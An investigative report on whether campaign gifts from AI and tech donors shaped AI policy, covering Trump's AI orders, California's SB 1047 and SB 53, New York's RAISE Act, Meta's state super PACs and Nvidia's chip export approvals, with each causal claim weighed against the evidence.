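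Congress's failure to act explains the escalation at least as well, because the administration had begun drafting the order as a fallback for the defence bill. AI companies were also lobbying heavily, and Bloomberg Government reports that they could cite the order as evidence of their growing influence in Washington.

Trump already supported preemption, which is evidence against the claim that the Brockmans' gift caused it. The only evidence for the narrower claim that the gift made the order tougher or earlier is timing. Drafts showing when the task force was added to the order, or messages about it between OpenAI and the White House, could strengthen or weaken that claim.

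Brockman also had access to the White House before his gift. The Revolving Door Project records that he was invited there for the Stargate announcement almost eight months earlier.

### The June 2026 order on reviewing new models

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed another order on AI. That day, a PAC funded almost entirely by Sacks and his wife gave MAGA Inc. $1 million, according to the Campaign Legal Center. The order asked AI companies to voluntarily let the government examine new models for 30 days. Trump had been about to sign a version with a 90-day review in May, but he postponed it after Sacks, his AI adviser until March, warned that it could be too onerous.

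The text had changed before the money arrived, so the payment could have influenced the text only if Trump or his staff knew the payment was coming. Sacks was still co-chair of the president's science council, so he could raise objections directly without a new contribution. The delay after his warning is good evidence that he had access, but only timing connects the delay to the $1 million.

Some observers think that donors got less than they wanted from Trump in 2026. Andreessen and Horowitz had said they supported him to protect the AI industry, but Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) argues that he was shutting it down and that they had really wanted access and power. The outcome does not reveal their motives in 2024, but it shows why access and policy should be assessed separately, since a donor can keep access to officials without getting the policy they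 want.

### How the Campaign Legal Center chooses its cases

The Campaign Legal Center's tracker pairs each "benefit given to Trump" with an "official action". According to *Exposing President Trump's Pay-to-Play Administration*, it contains over three dozen of "the most egregious examples", in categories such as pardons, ambassadorships and dropped investigations. The centre does not give a minimum amount for a benefit, a maximum interval between benefit and action, or a rule for deciding what is egregious. The centre still said at the launch that the tracker offered "a full picture" of pay-to-play corruption in the administration.

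Each entry in the tracker requires both a gift and a favour. Like Moore's list of favours, the tracker is useful for finding leads and dates, but a listing does not show influence, and a missing entry does not rule it out. The version updated in August 2026 includes Sacks's $1 million but not the Brockmans' $25 million.

The entries are also hard to add up. The $12 million from Andreessen and Horowitz appears under the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and again under their own firm. Amazon's entry mentions more than $500 million in federal contracts over three years, but part of that period was before Trump returned to office.

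The tracker's most detailed case does not involve AI. Extremity Care, which makes expensive bandages, and its chief executive gave MAGA Inc. $7.5 million in February 2025. The executive then dined with Trump and showed him a flier opposing a planned limit on Medicare payments. Trump reportedly posted the flier online the next day, and the administration delayed the plan in April. No AI entry documents a donor's request, Trump's response and a policy change this closely.

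Judging whether ballroom donors were favoured also requires a comparison. Salesforce made two commitments of $1 million each, and the Army awarded it a contract worth up to $5.6 billion after the first and before the second. The Pentagon said there was only one bid. That could explain the award without favouritism, but the lack of other bids may itself need explaining. A fairer test would compare how often donors and similar non-donors won contracts. CREW's *Fifteen companies have contributed to at least three of Trump’s pet projects* (2026) identifies repeat donors, who should have done best if gifts earned contracts.

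### How the administration treated OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic offer the closest comparison between a company whose leaders gave heavily and one whose leaders did not, because they sell similar products to the same government. Altman, Tools for Humanity and the Brockmans gave Trump's committees $31 million, while Anthropic gave $50,000.

| Date | Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
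| June and July 2025 | Pentagon contracts for advanced AI | Up to $200 million | Up to $200 million |
| February 2026 | Dispute over military use of AI | New agreement for classified work | Order to agencies to stop using its models |
| October 2026 | FTC inquiry into consumer protection | Subpoena | Subpoena, then demands for executives' testimony |

In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it awarded Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same ceiling. Donors linked to OpenAI had already given $6 million by then, so the equal ceilings are evidence against favouritism at that stage.

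In February 2026, five months after the Brockmans' gift, Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement the same day. A federal judge temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic in March. Amodei had written in a leaked memo that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not donated to Trump, while OpenAI and Brockman had. He later apologised for the memo's tone.

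Amodei's explanation is plausible, but he was a party to the dispute and offered no document to support it. OpenAI said its agreement ruled out similar uses, which makes the difference in treatment more suspicious. But OpenAI accepted contract terms that Anthropic would not, and Anthropic had just given $20 million to a network that opposed the White House on state AI laws. The companies differed in too many ways for a comparison of just the two to show what caused the difference in treatment, so this case rates as "timing only".

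The FTC's inquiry is evidence against the idea that gifts to Trump influenced the White House's AI decisions. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency had demanded documents from both companies, reportedly including material on safety incidents and privacy. OpenAI was subpoenaed despite $31 million in gifts connected to the company. Trump had removed the agency's Democratic commissioners in 2025, so he was in a strong position to discourage the inquiry if he wanted to protect a donor.

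This is evidence against the claim that the gifts bought OpenAI protection from investigation, though it does not rule out gentler treatment later. Axios reported that the FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. If those people included OpenAI's executives, the FTC was still treating the two companies alike. Otherwise, the difference would need an explanation. Any difference in the penalties the companies eventually face would need one too.

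## Tracing money through state AI laws

California and New York enacted AI safety laws in late 2025, both weaker than their sponsors' original bills. AI donors had already given to both governors and to many legislators. Checking whether those gifts affected the laws requires state records, which are more scattered than the FEC's and follow different rules.

### Searching state records

Each state runs its own database. California's Secretary of State publishes itemised reports for candidates and ballot measures, and New York's State Board of Elections publishes that state's reports. As with federal records, a search should start with the politician's own committee, but it must then cover any other ways of giving the state allows.

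In California, the quickest way to start tracing contributions is through lists published by the state's Fair Political Practices Commission, the FPPC (2026). They show the ten largest contributors to each committee that was formed for one candidate or ballot measure and has raised at least $1 million. If a contributor is itself a committee, the list also names that committee's main donors, which readers have to look up themselves on the FEC's site. In the 90 days before an election, the FPPC tries to update the lists within one business day of getting new information.

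Adding up the gifts on these lists can overstate the total, because gifts to a committee that campaigns on several measures appear under each one. For example, $32.4 million from one union-sponsored committee appears three times. The lists also mix AI money with other tech money. Building a Better California, whose top donors include the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, gave $393.7 million to committees on the lists, nearly all for campaigns about taxes. Counting that as AI money would obscure the gifts that concern AI.

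Some money that helps California politicians never enters their campaign accounts. Officials may ask a company to donate to a nonprofit, and the state publishes these "behested payments". In 2025, Meta made 34 of them, worth $1,245,000, at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom and legislators from both parties, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Donors may also give without limit to a ballot measure that a governor is campaigning for, whereas they could give at most $32,400 to Newsom's 2022 re-election committee, as Bloomberg Government's *Wealthy Donors Fuel Newsom’s $13 Million California Recall Fight* reported.

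New York lets an individual give a candidate for governor up to $18,000 and a corporation up to $5,000. The report that Governor Kathy Hochul filed in January 2026 covered contributions from 12 July 2025 to 11 January 2026, so voters could not see who had given to her that autumn until after she had decided on the state's AI bill. She also stayed out of New York's public matching programme. According to *Hochul Avoids Campaign Matching Funds* (Bragg and Garber, 2026), this let her avoid a rule on disclosing fundraisers. Her reports list donors and amounts, but readers need press coverage to learn who raised the money.

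Lobbying records in either state can be just as hard to connect to one bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of that year, but the sum covered dozens of policies.

### California's veto and signature

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both of California's main AI safety bills. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. The two bills make a better comparison than most in this field because they had the same author, went to the same governor and drew interest from most of the same companies.

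| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Developers of models costing more than $100 million to train, and those supplying the computing power | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Test models for dangerous capabilities and put safeguards in place | Publish a safety framework, review it yearly and report serious incidents within 15 days |
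| Consequences | Liability for harm if the developer had not taken reasonable care | Fines of up to $1 million |

SB 1047 would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee development. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom first noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He argued that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

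Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 casts doubt on the first of those objections, that SB 1047 missed small models. SB 53 also covers only the largest models, and it is even narrower because it places most of its duties on companies with large revenues. The best explanation for his two decisions is that SB 1047 demanded more of developers. It exposed them to lawsuits, while SB 53 mostly requires them to disclose what they do. After the veto, Newsom had also asked a panel of academics for advice, and its June 2025 report recommended more transparency from developers.

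The industry wanted lighter duties too. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* says Andreessen Horowitz led the campaign against SB 1047, alongside the start-up investor Y Combinator. Google lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi said it could stifle innovation. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic cautiously judged it good on balance. Transformer wanted Newsom to sign, and its account of his motives is opinion, but it also reports facts about opponents' access to him. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist. Ron Conway, the investor who later funded Think Big, was close to Newsom and reportedly lobbied hard to defeat the bill.

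Days before the veto, Newsom said that such a decision "depends on who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times. He came close to admitting that access matters, but he was talking about how persuasive the callers were and did not say that contributors could reach him more easily.

### What tech donors had given Newsom

Tech donors gave their largest gifts to campaigns on which Newsom's future depended. These included his defence against a recall election in 2021 and Proposition 50, his 2025 measure to redraw congressional districts in the Democrats' favour.

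| Donor | Gift | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | $3 million | Against the recall, 2021 |
| Reed Hastings | $2 million | Proposition 50, 2025 |
| Laurene Powell Jobs, widow of Steve Jobs | $200,000 | Against the recall, 2021 |
| Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google | $100,000 | Against the recall, 2021 |
| Eric Schmidt | $32,400 | Newsom's 2022 re-election |
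| Paul Graham, co-founder of Y Combinator | $500,000 | Proposition 50, 2025 |
| Ron Conway | Pledged support, no amount reported | Proposition 50, 2025 |
| Douglas Leone of Sequoia Capital and his wife | $149,800 | For the recall, 2021 |

The Washington Examiner's *Gavin Newsom rakes in more Big Tech donations to stave off recall* reported the gifts opposing Newsom's recall, and the Los Angeles Times' *These tech investors are spending big on either side of California recall* (2021) reported Leone's gift. San Jose Inside reported Hastings's gift to Proposition 50, and Gizmodo reported the support from Graham and Conway.

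Donors made the recall gifts three years before SB 1047 reached Newsom, when hardly anyone was thinking about AI safety laws. The gifts could have earned goodwill, but they could not have been payment for a veto. Conway's case is more suggestive because he had a relationship with the governor and a strong view on the bill. But Newsom was also hearing from Pelosi, OpenAI and companies whose taxes the state depends on. The claim that gifts caused the veto therefore rates as "timing only".

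Proposition 50 provides a second test. KQED's *Newsom Staved Off the Recall* noted that the 2021 recall let donors give unlimited sums while hundreds of bills awaited Newsom's signature. The same overlap occurred in 2025, when voters decided on Proposition 50 in November and Newsom had until 13 October to act on that year's AI bills. Graham and Conway, who had both sided with SB 1047's opponents, backed Newsom's measure that summer, but he still signed SB 53.

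If Graham and Conway wanted Newsom to veto the bill, the gifts did not persuade him. But Graham's $500,000 was about 0.5% of the $102.4 million that the California Secretary of State lists for Newsom's committee, and the bill had lost many of the provisions that investors disliked by the time it reached Newsom. To show that the gifts failed, one would need to know what Graham and Conway thought of the final text.

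### How SB 53 lost its stricter clauses

Wiener made the important concessions before the bill reached the governor. According to the San Francisco Public Press (2026), late amendments cut the fines, narrowed whistleblower protections and removed outside audits. Another amendment requires developers to tell the state about the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) only if the theft leads to death or injury, so the report no longer serves as an early warning.

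Industry lobbyists had told Wiener they disliked the earlier drafts, and many tech representatives came to the Capitol in the final weeks. Identifying which of them asked for which change would require Wiener's correspondence. He did not respond to the Public Press's request for those records, and the Legislature denied it under an exemption for lawmakers' letters.

CalMatters reports that Meta put $20 million into a new state committee in July 2025. In August, Meta gave $150,000 to the California Democratic Party and up to $5,900 each to 20 sitting legislators from both parties, weeks before they voted on SB 53. A researcher could compare how those 20 voted on the bill and its amendments with how colleagues from the same party and similar districts voted. Until someone does, the only evidence linking Meta's gifts to the amendments is their timing.

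Google made a $10,000 behested payment at Wiener's request that June. The payment is too small to explain much, and Wiener had spent two years writing bills that Google opposed or lobbied on. In October 2026, Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC backing Wiener. He had written both bills long before then, so the gift cannot explain them, but it could still encourage other legislators to write similar ones.

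Lobbying was a bigger and more direct effort than the gifts to legislators. Meta spent at least $4.6 million lobbying state officials in 2025, its highest total since it began in 2010, and Google spent more than $3.5 million. Anthropic, the only major AI company to endorse SB 53 publicly, spent about $200,000. The bill passed even though Meta and Google together outspent Anthropic by roughly 40 to 1, but all of these sums also cover lobbying on other issues. Much of the $10 million Google spent in 2024, for example, went to fighting a bill that would have made it pay news publishers.

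Newsom also had reasons to regulate the industry lightly. California relies on tech profits to balance its budget, and he may run for president in 2028, when Silicon Valley donors could help him, as LAist points out. In 2025 he vetoed a bill restricting children's use of AI chatbots that tech groups had run advertisements against. He has mostly signed disclosure rules and vetoed rules that would prohibit company practices. Concern for donors, concern for tax revenue and his own view of good policy could each explain that pattern equally well.

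### Three versions of the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Hochul took six months to act on it. New York governors can sign a bill on condition that lawmakers later pass agreed amendments. Hochul has used these "chapter amendments" more than any predecessor, on about one bill in seven, according to MultiState (2025). Her first proposal, on 9 December, replaced the whole bill with text taken almost word for word from SB 53. The sponsors, Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, then won back some of what had been cut.

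| Clause | As passed in June | Hochul's first proposal | Agreed on 19 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Those with annual revenue over $500 million | Same as her proposal |
| Unsafe models | No release if tests found an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | No ban |
| Safety plan | Specific protections, many of them described "in detail" | The developer's general approach | How the developer handles each risk, in detail |
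| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What companies must report | Harm, and evidence of an increased risk of harm | Mostly harm that has already happened | Mostly harm that has happened, or that the company reasonably believes has happened |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New oversight office | None | None | One in the Department of Financial Services |

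Issie Lapowsky's December 2025 article for Transformer is the source for the details of Hochul's proposal, and City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) is the main source for those of the final deal. The threshold matters most for start-ups such as Safe Superintelligence, which may train very large models before they earn any revenue. The original bill would have covered such a company, but the final law exempts it from the main duties.

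The San Francisco Public Press says the provisions New York copied from California's law match its text by about 95%. That figure covers only the copied provisions. New York's law goes beyond California's with its shorter deadline, second tier of fines and new office.

### Who wanted the changes, and what they gave

Industry groups had asked for much of this. Tech:NYC, which lobbies for the city's technology companies, wanted the RAISE Act to look more like California's law, according to The American Prospect. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, two national trade groups, wanted a veto. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found in state and advertising records that the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital ads against New York's AI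 bills.

But Hochul's first proposal went further than Tech:NYC had requested. Lapowsky's sources said the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. This makes it less likely that Hochul was just passing on a donor's demands. Her staff could have copied SB 53 because it was already law and another Democratic governor had signed it. By copying it, they also adopted the concessions that lobbyists had won in Sacramento, whether or not anyone in Albany asked for them.

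Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). That could justify a clearer definition of a safety incident, but it does not explain why she cut the fines by 90%.

Hochul's gifts from AI donors came largely from people on the other side of the argument. LittleSis (2026), a research group that tracks wealthy donors, says she received at least $202,000 from 17 AI donors in the January filing period, but its list adds up to $220,000 from 19 donors. Of that $220,000, $195,000 came from 14 people with ties to Anthropic, AI safety or policy research, or effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Many had probably attended a fundraiser that Bores co-hosted for Hochul on 3 October, which raised nearly $250,000.

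People and companies more likely to want a weaker law gave much less under their own names. Two OpenAI executives gave a combined $10,000, two Google employees $18,000, Microsoft's president $7,500 and Meta $5,000, for a total of $40,500. Most of the money LittleSis identified came from circles that wanted the stronger version of the law, so a headline saying Hochul took "AI money" before weakening an AI law would be true but misleading.

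This comparison leaves out an important part of the industry's fundraising. Conway and Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, helped Hochul raise money on a trip to San Francisco, and neither has published a total. Their guests may work in finance or property, in which case they would not appear on a list of AI donors. The Public Press also says that Leading the Future gave to Hochul's campaign, but LittleSis lists no such gift. LittleSis concentrated on donors of $5,000 or more and identified about two thirds of the money she raised, so it could have missed the gift. A search of the state database for the super PAC's name would show whether it gave.

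The American Prospect's sources suggested that Hochul waited months to act on the bill so she could raise money from both sides. She did raise money from both sides, but New York governors often take until December to decide on difficult bills, and negotiations with the legislature would have taken time anyway. Her spokesperson said donations don't affect her decisions, but this is weak evidence because a spokesperson would say so whether or not it was true.

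Hochul may also have feared the super PACs. One of Lapowsky's sources, who had seen the proposal, said, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Leading the Future released its first advertisement attacking Bores that same week, more than six months before his primary, so the group may well have had Hochul in mind. But the source was guessing, and Hochul, with a 20-point lead in the polls, had less to fear than a candidate in a crowded primary.

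Hochul also faced federal pressure. Trump announced that week that he would sign an executive order against state AI laws, and he signed it two days after she sent her proposal. Matching New York's bill to California's law weakened the argument that states were creating a patchwork of rules, and Tech:NYC praised the final deal for that reason. Hochul presented her signing of the bill as defiance of the federal government, which she said "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI."

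The claim that industry gifts weakened the RAISE Act rates as "timing only". So does the opposite claim, that Bores's fundraiser saved the bill from a veto, since insiders already thought a veto unlikely in early October. The known gifts are at least evidence against the idea that the side that gave more simply got the text it wanted. By contrast, Hochul raised more than $243,000 from Broadway producers, about as much as Bores's event brought in, and then proposed another $150 million for their tax credit. That evidence is also only timing, but it shows why the record should include the AI safety donors' disappointment alongside other donors' successes.

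### The second round in New York, 2026

Lawmakers still had to pass the amendment agreed in the December deal, which Bores and Gounardes introduced in early January. If the legislature had not passed it, the original RAISE Act, with its ban on unsafe models and its $30 million fines, would have taken effect on 19 March. This second round is the best-documented state fight of 2026 for tracing money, because the drafts are public and the donors on both sides had filed reports.

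On paper, the sponsors could therefore have kept the stronger law. MultiState notes that no rule forces the legislature to honour such a deal, although no legislature has ever broken one. A sponsor who broke a deal could expect the governor to veto his later bills. Gounardes said he was happy with the outcome but not satisfied, and planned to return to the issue.

Both networks took in a great deal of money during these months. Andreessen and Horowitz made their second round of gifts to Leading the Future in February, and the network kept attacking Bores for the original bill while he was sponsoring the weaker one. Anthropic made its first $20 million gift to Public First Action, and that network began advertising for Bores.

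None of this visibly changed the text. On 2 January, the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) described the agreed terms as a $500 million revenue threshold, lower penalties and a new office. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Hochul signed an amendment with the same terms on 27 March. It also lists provisions on incident response and ownership disclosure that New York added to California's model. The law takes effect in January 2027.

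The main terms of New York's law did not change after the December deal, which is evidence that the contributions of early 2026 neither strengthened nor weakened it. This is weaker evidence about the contributions and threats of 2025, which came before the deal. Donors content with the deal also had no reason to press for more.

### Super PACs for state elections

Meta built the largest operation aimed at state politicians. By early 2026 it had put $65 million into two super PACs, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). That and the $119 million already traced to the two national networks add up to $184 million, which probably explains the Campaign Legal Center's total of more than $180 million.

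| Committee | Funders | Amount | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Technology Excellence Project | Meta | About $45 million, by subtraction | Several states |
| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | Meta | $20 million | California |
| California Leads | Meta, Google and the venture firm SV Angel | More than $10 million | California |
| American Mission Florida | Leading the Future | $3 million by March 2026 | Florida |

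California Leads had more than $9.5 million in cash at the end of 2025. Nathan Click, a longtime adviser to Newsom, helps run it, according to Simple News Channel's *‘Woke up the sleeping giant’* (2026). Hiring him gave the companies someone who knew the governor well, a benefit that would not appear in a list of gifts to Newsom.

ArcaMax reported that Meta announced the American Technology Excellence Project while SB 53 was awaiting Newsom's decision. Meta had already funded its California committee by then. The threat of Meta's political spending did not stop legislators from passing the bill or Newsom from signing it, though it could have encouraged legislators to accept the late amendments. Newsom was a weak target in any case because term limits barred him from running for governor again.

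Catherine Bracy, whose nonprofit TechEquity favours AI regulation, told CalMatters that a war chest has "a chilling effect" even on legislators whom nobody has attacked. She may be right, but she named no legislator who had backed down.

Spending on candidates is harder to trace than contributions to PACs. In Texas, a Meta-backed PAC spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries, including races for comptroller and the legislature, according to The Texas Tribune. The legislature next meets in 2027 and will probably take up data centres, in which Meta has a direct interest. Researchers can then compare the votes of legislators the PAC helped with those of similar colleagues it did not.

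In California, the FPPC's lists show only two entries for these committees, totaling about 2% of the $30 million the committees had received by the end of 2025. In one, California Leads gave $100,000 to a group supporting David Penaloza for a state Assembly seat. That was under a tenth of the $1.15 million from the group's top contributors, and unions put $2.13 million into a committee for his opponent, Jessie Lopez, so California Leads' donation would explain little of either a win or a loss. The other entry is $602,000 from Meta's own committee for a housing bond.

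Most of the committees' spending on candidates would be in their own reports to the Secretary of State, because the FPPC's lists cover only committees formed for a single contest. The lists also do not record who won. Calculating a success rate for Meta's candidates requires matching the committees' reports to the certified results and, as with Fairshake, separating safe seats from close ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which funded or inspired opposite sides in Manhattan, each gave $500,000 to the same housing bond campaign as Meta. These gifts suggest that AI companies also spend in California to build goodwill with its politicians in general. Donations in the governor's race suggest the same. Meta gave $245,000 to a committee supporting Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, shortly before the June primary. Brin, Chris Larsen and Joe Lonsdale each gave to both a rival Democrat, Matt Mahan, and the Republican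 Steve Hilton, according to Washington Examiner's *Tech billionaires line up behind Xavier Becerra in California governor race*. Donors who fund two opponents probably care more about access to the winner than about who wins.

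## Tracing money through chip export decisions

Nvidia makes most of the chips that train and run advanced AI models, and it has pressed both the Biden and Trump administrations to let it sell more of them to China. It gave $25 million for Trump's White House ballroom in October 2025, and two months later Trump allowed it to sell China a far more powerful chip than the rules had permitted. Yet the government also tightened the rules on Nvidia's sales at times when Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, had been courting Trump and the company had already given to him.

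### How the Commerce Department licenses chip sales

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which American products need an export licence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, the government restricts only a small share of technology exports to China in practice, but that share includes the most advanced AI chips. Whether a chip needs a licence depends on its performance, its destination, the buyer and the intended use. If it needs one, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults other departments, then approves the sale, refuses it or sets conditions.

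BIS can change export policy by publishing a rule, by telling one company that a particular product now needs a licence, or by judging applications more or less strictly. Trump can direct all of this without Congress, so donors to his projects are giving to the person with the most power over the outcome.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) describes how Nvidia designed chips that fell just under each new limit, first the H800 and then the H20.

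### Gifts, meetings and decisions in order

Nvidia has made two known gifts to Trump's projects, both from the company rather than from Huang personally. *Big Tech Embraces Trump* (Claypool, 2026) lists Nvidia among the technology companies that gave $1 million to the inauguration. *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (Novaknown, 2026) traces the second gift. The table also includes Huang's main reported contacts with Trump.

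| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2025 | Nvidia gives $1 million to the inaugural committee | Gift |
| 31 January 2025 | Huang meets Trump at the White House | Contact |
| Early April 2025 | Huang attends a dinner at Mar-a-Lago | Contact |
| 9–14 April 2025 | The government requires a licence for H20 sales to China | Tighter |
| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department announces the repeal of Biden's diffusion rule | Looser |
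| 10 July 2025 | Huang meets Trump | Contact |
| 14 July 2025 | Nvidia says the government will license the H20 after all | Looser |
| August 2025 | Huang meets Trump; the government asks for 15% of H20 revenue from China | Contact, then terms |
| October 2025 | Nvidia commits $25 million to the ballroom | Gift |
| 2 November 2025 | Trump says the most advanced chips are for the United States only | Request refused |
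| 3 December 2025 | Huang meets Trump | Contact |
| Early December 2025 | Congress leaves the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill | Looser |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump approves H200 sales to China for a 25% share | Looser |
| January 2026 | BIS sets the conditions for H200 licences | Terms |
| March 2026 | Trump names Huang to his science council | Contact |
| 8 October 2026 | Trump presents Huang with the National Medal of Science | Contact |
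| 12 November 2026 | Huang resigns from Nvidia | Other |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS restricts chips for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |
| 23 November 2026 | Nvidia reinstates Huang after Trump presses for it | Contact |

The medal's date comes from a photo caption in *Nvidia's $25 million ballroom gift and chips in China* (LaForge, 2026).

Before the $25 million gift, Nvidia got the outcome it wanted in two of three decisions. Afterwards it got two of four, counting Trump's refusal to share the most advanced chips. The decisions differ too much in importance for these counts to measure the gift's effect, but Nvidia's record did not obviously improve after it gave 25 times as much.

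### The repeal of the diffusion rule

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and other countries under arms embargoes remained largely shut out. Nvidia criticized the rule the day it came out. The Trump administration announced its repeal two days before companies had to start complying.

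Nvidia donated to Trump's inauguration before the repeal, but Oracle, Microsoft and several governments whose countries faced caps had also objected to the rule by then. Trump was also repealing other Biden policies, including the 2023 order on AI. The repeal benefited every American company that sold advanced chips abroad, whether or not it had given to Trump. The claim that Nvidia's gift caused the repeal is therefore rated "timing only".

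### Gulf chip approvals and the Trump family's business

The repeal removed the caps on the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia just as Trump began a tour of the Gulf. During the trip, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework that could let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, helped negotiate the deal, according to the Campaign Legal Center. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

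Gulf investors were doing business with the Trump family during this period. In May 2025, the family's cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial, announced that an Abu Dhabi fund would use its stablecoin to make a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2026 that investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million four days before Trump's inauguration.

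These deals are not contributions, because investors receive an asset or a service in return, so the money would not appear in FEC records. The *New York Times* investigated the chip and cryptocurrency deals in September 2025 and found no evidence that one had been explicitly offered in return for the other. The documented facts show a serious conflict of interest, but only timing connects the investments to the chip approvals.

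### The dinner at Mar-a-Lago

In early April 2025, Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago where seats reportedly cost $1 million. NPR reported on 9 April that after the dinner the White House had paused its plan to restrict the H20, the most powerful chip Nvidia could still sell to China. NPR's sources also said Nvidia had promised to invest more in American data centres, so the dinner was not the only possible reason for the pause.

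But according to Nvidia's later filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government told the company on 9 April, the day of NPR's report, that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. On 14 April, the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. The same day, Nvidia announced plans to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States with its partners. On 15 April it disclosed the restriction and said it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments.

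NPR's sources may have been out of date, or the White House may have granted a reprieve and reversed it within days. Either way, the dinner and the promised investment did not protect the H20, although Trump clearly had the power to extend any reprieve. This is evidence that they did not influence the decision to restrict the chip, though the dinner could have delayed it slightly.

The reported price of a seat also doesn't show that Huang paid it. If the money went to a super PAC such as MAGA Inc., a payment from Huang or Nvidia should appear on the PAC's Schedule A.

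### The H20 reversal

Three months later, the government changed course. Huang met Trump on 10 July, and on 14 July Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant H20 licences. In August, Trump said he had asked for 20% of the revenue from these sales and Huang had talked him down to 15%. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) notes that AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, agreed to the same share for its own chip.

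Huang's personal lobbying probably contributed to the reversal. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* cites a December 2026 Congressional Research Service report, which finds that his advocacy and direct talks with Trump appear to have played a role. The case that gifts contributed is much weaker. Nvidia made its only known gift up to that point around the inauguration, before both the April restriction and its reversal, so the gift cannot explain why the two decisions differed.

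AMD got the same terms as Nvidia, though it is not among the million-dollar inaugural donors that Claypool names. This counts against the idea that Trump gave Nvidia special treatment because it donated. Nvidia's efforts may still have changed the policy for both companies, because a government that wanted to sell chips to China had little reason to exclude AMD.

We rate the claim that gifts caused the reversal as "timing only". The reversal was worth less to Nvidia than it first seemed, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

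### The $25 million request

Huang described the ballroom gift under oath on 1 December 2026, in a closed interview with House investigators that lasted nearly 12 hours. He said someone from the White House contacted a member of his team in October 2025 and "presented options of what other people have done". Nvidia's board chose $25 million, the top option. According to Novaknown, Huang said it had not occurred to him that the request was inappropriate.

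Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, said after the interview that the administration had sought the donation, according to The Asian Age's *US Lawmaker* (2026). The transcript supports this, but it doesn't support Meeks's further claim, reported by Novaknown, that Trump had asked for the money himself. NBC News, citing one unnamed source, identified the caller as Meredith O'Rourke, a Trump fundraiser who works outside government.

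Huang's testimony is direct evidence that someone acting for the White House asked Nvidia for money while Trump was deciding what the company could sell, but not that the money affected the decision. Huang said there was "no relationship" between the two. Nvidia might also have paid because it feared the consequences of refusing.

Nvidia asked to remain anonymous, and the White House left it off the list of donors it published in November 2025. Huang had already told reporters in October that Nvidia had donated, but not how much. Anonymity would have hidden the amount from voters but not from the White House.

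### What Trump wanted before the ballroom gift

Trump was willing to sell China better chips before anyone asked Nvidia to donate to the ballroom. In August 2025 he said he might allow a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation, with 30% to 50% of its power removed. The H200 belongs to the generation before Blackwell. Like the official in the earlier example who had long favoured repeal, Trump was therefore fairly likely to approve such a sale whether or not money influenced him.

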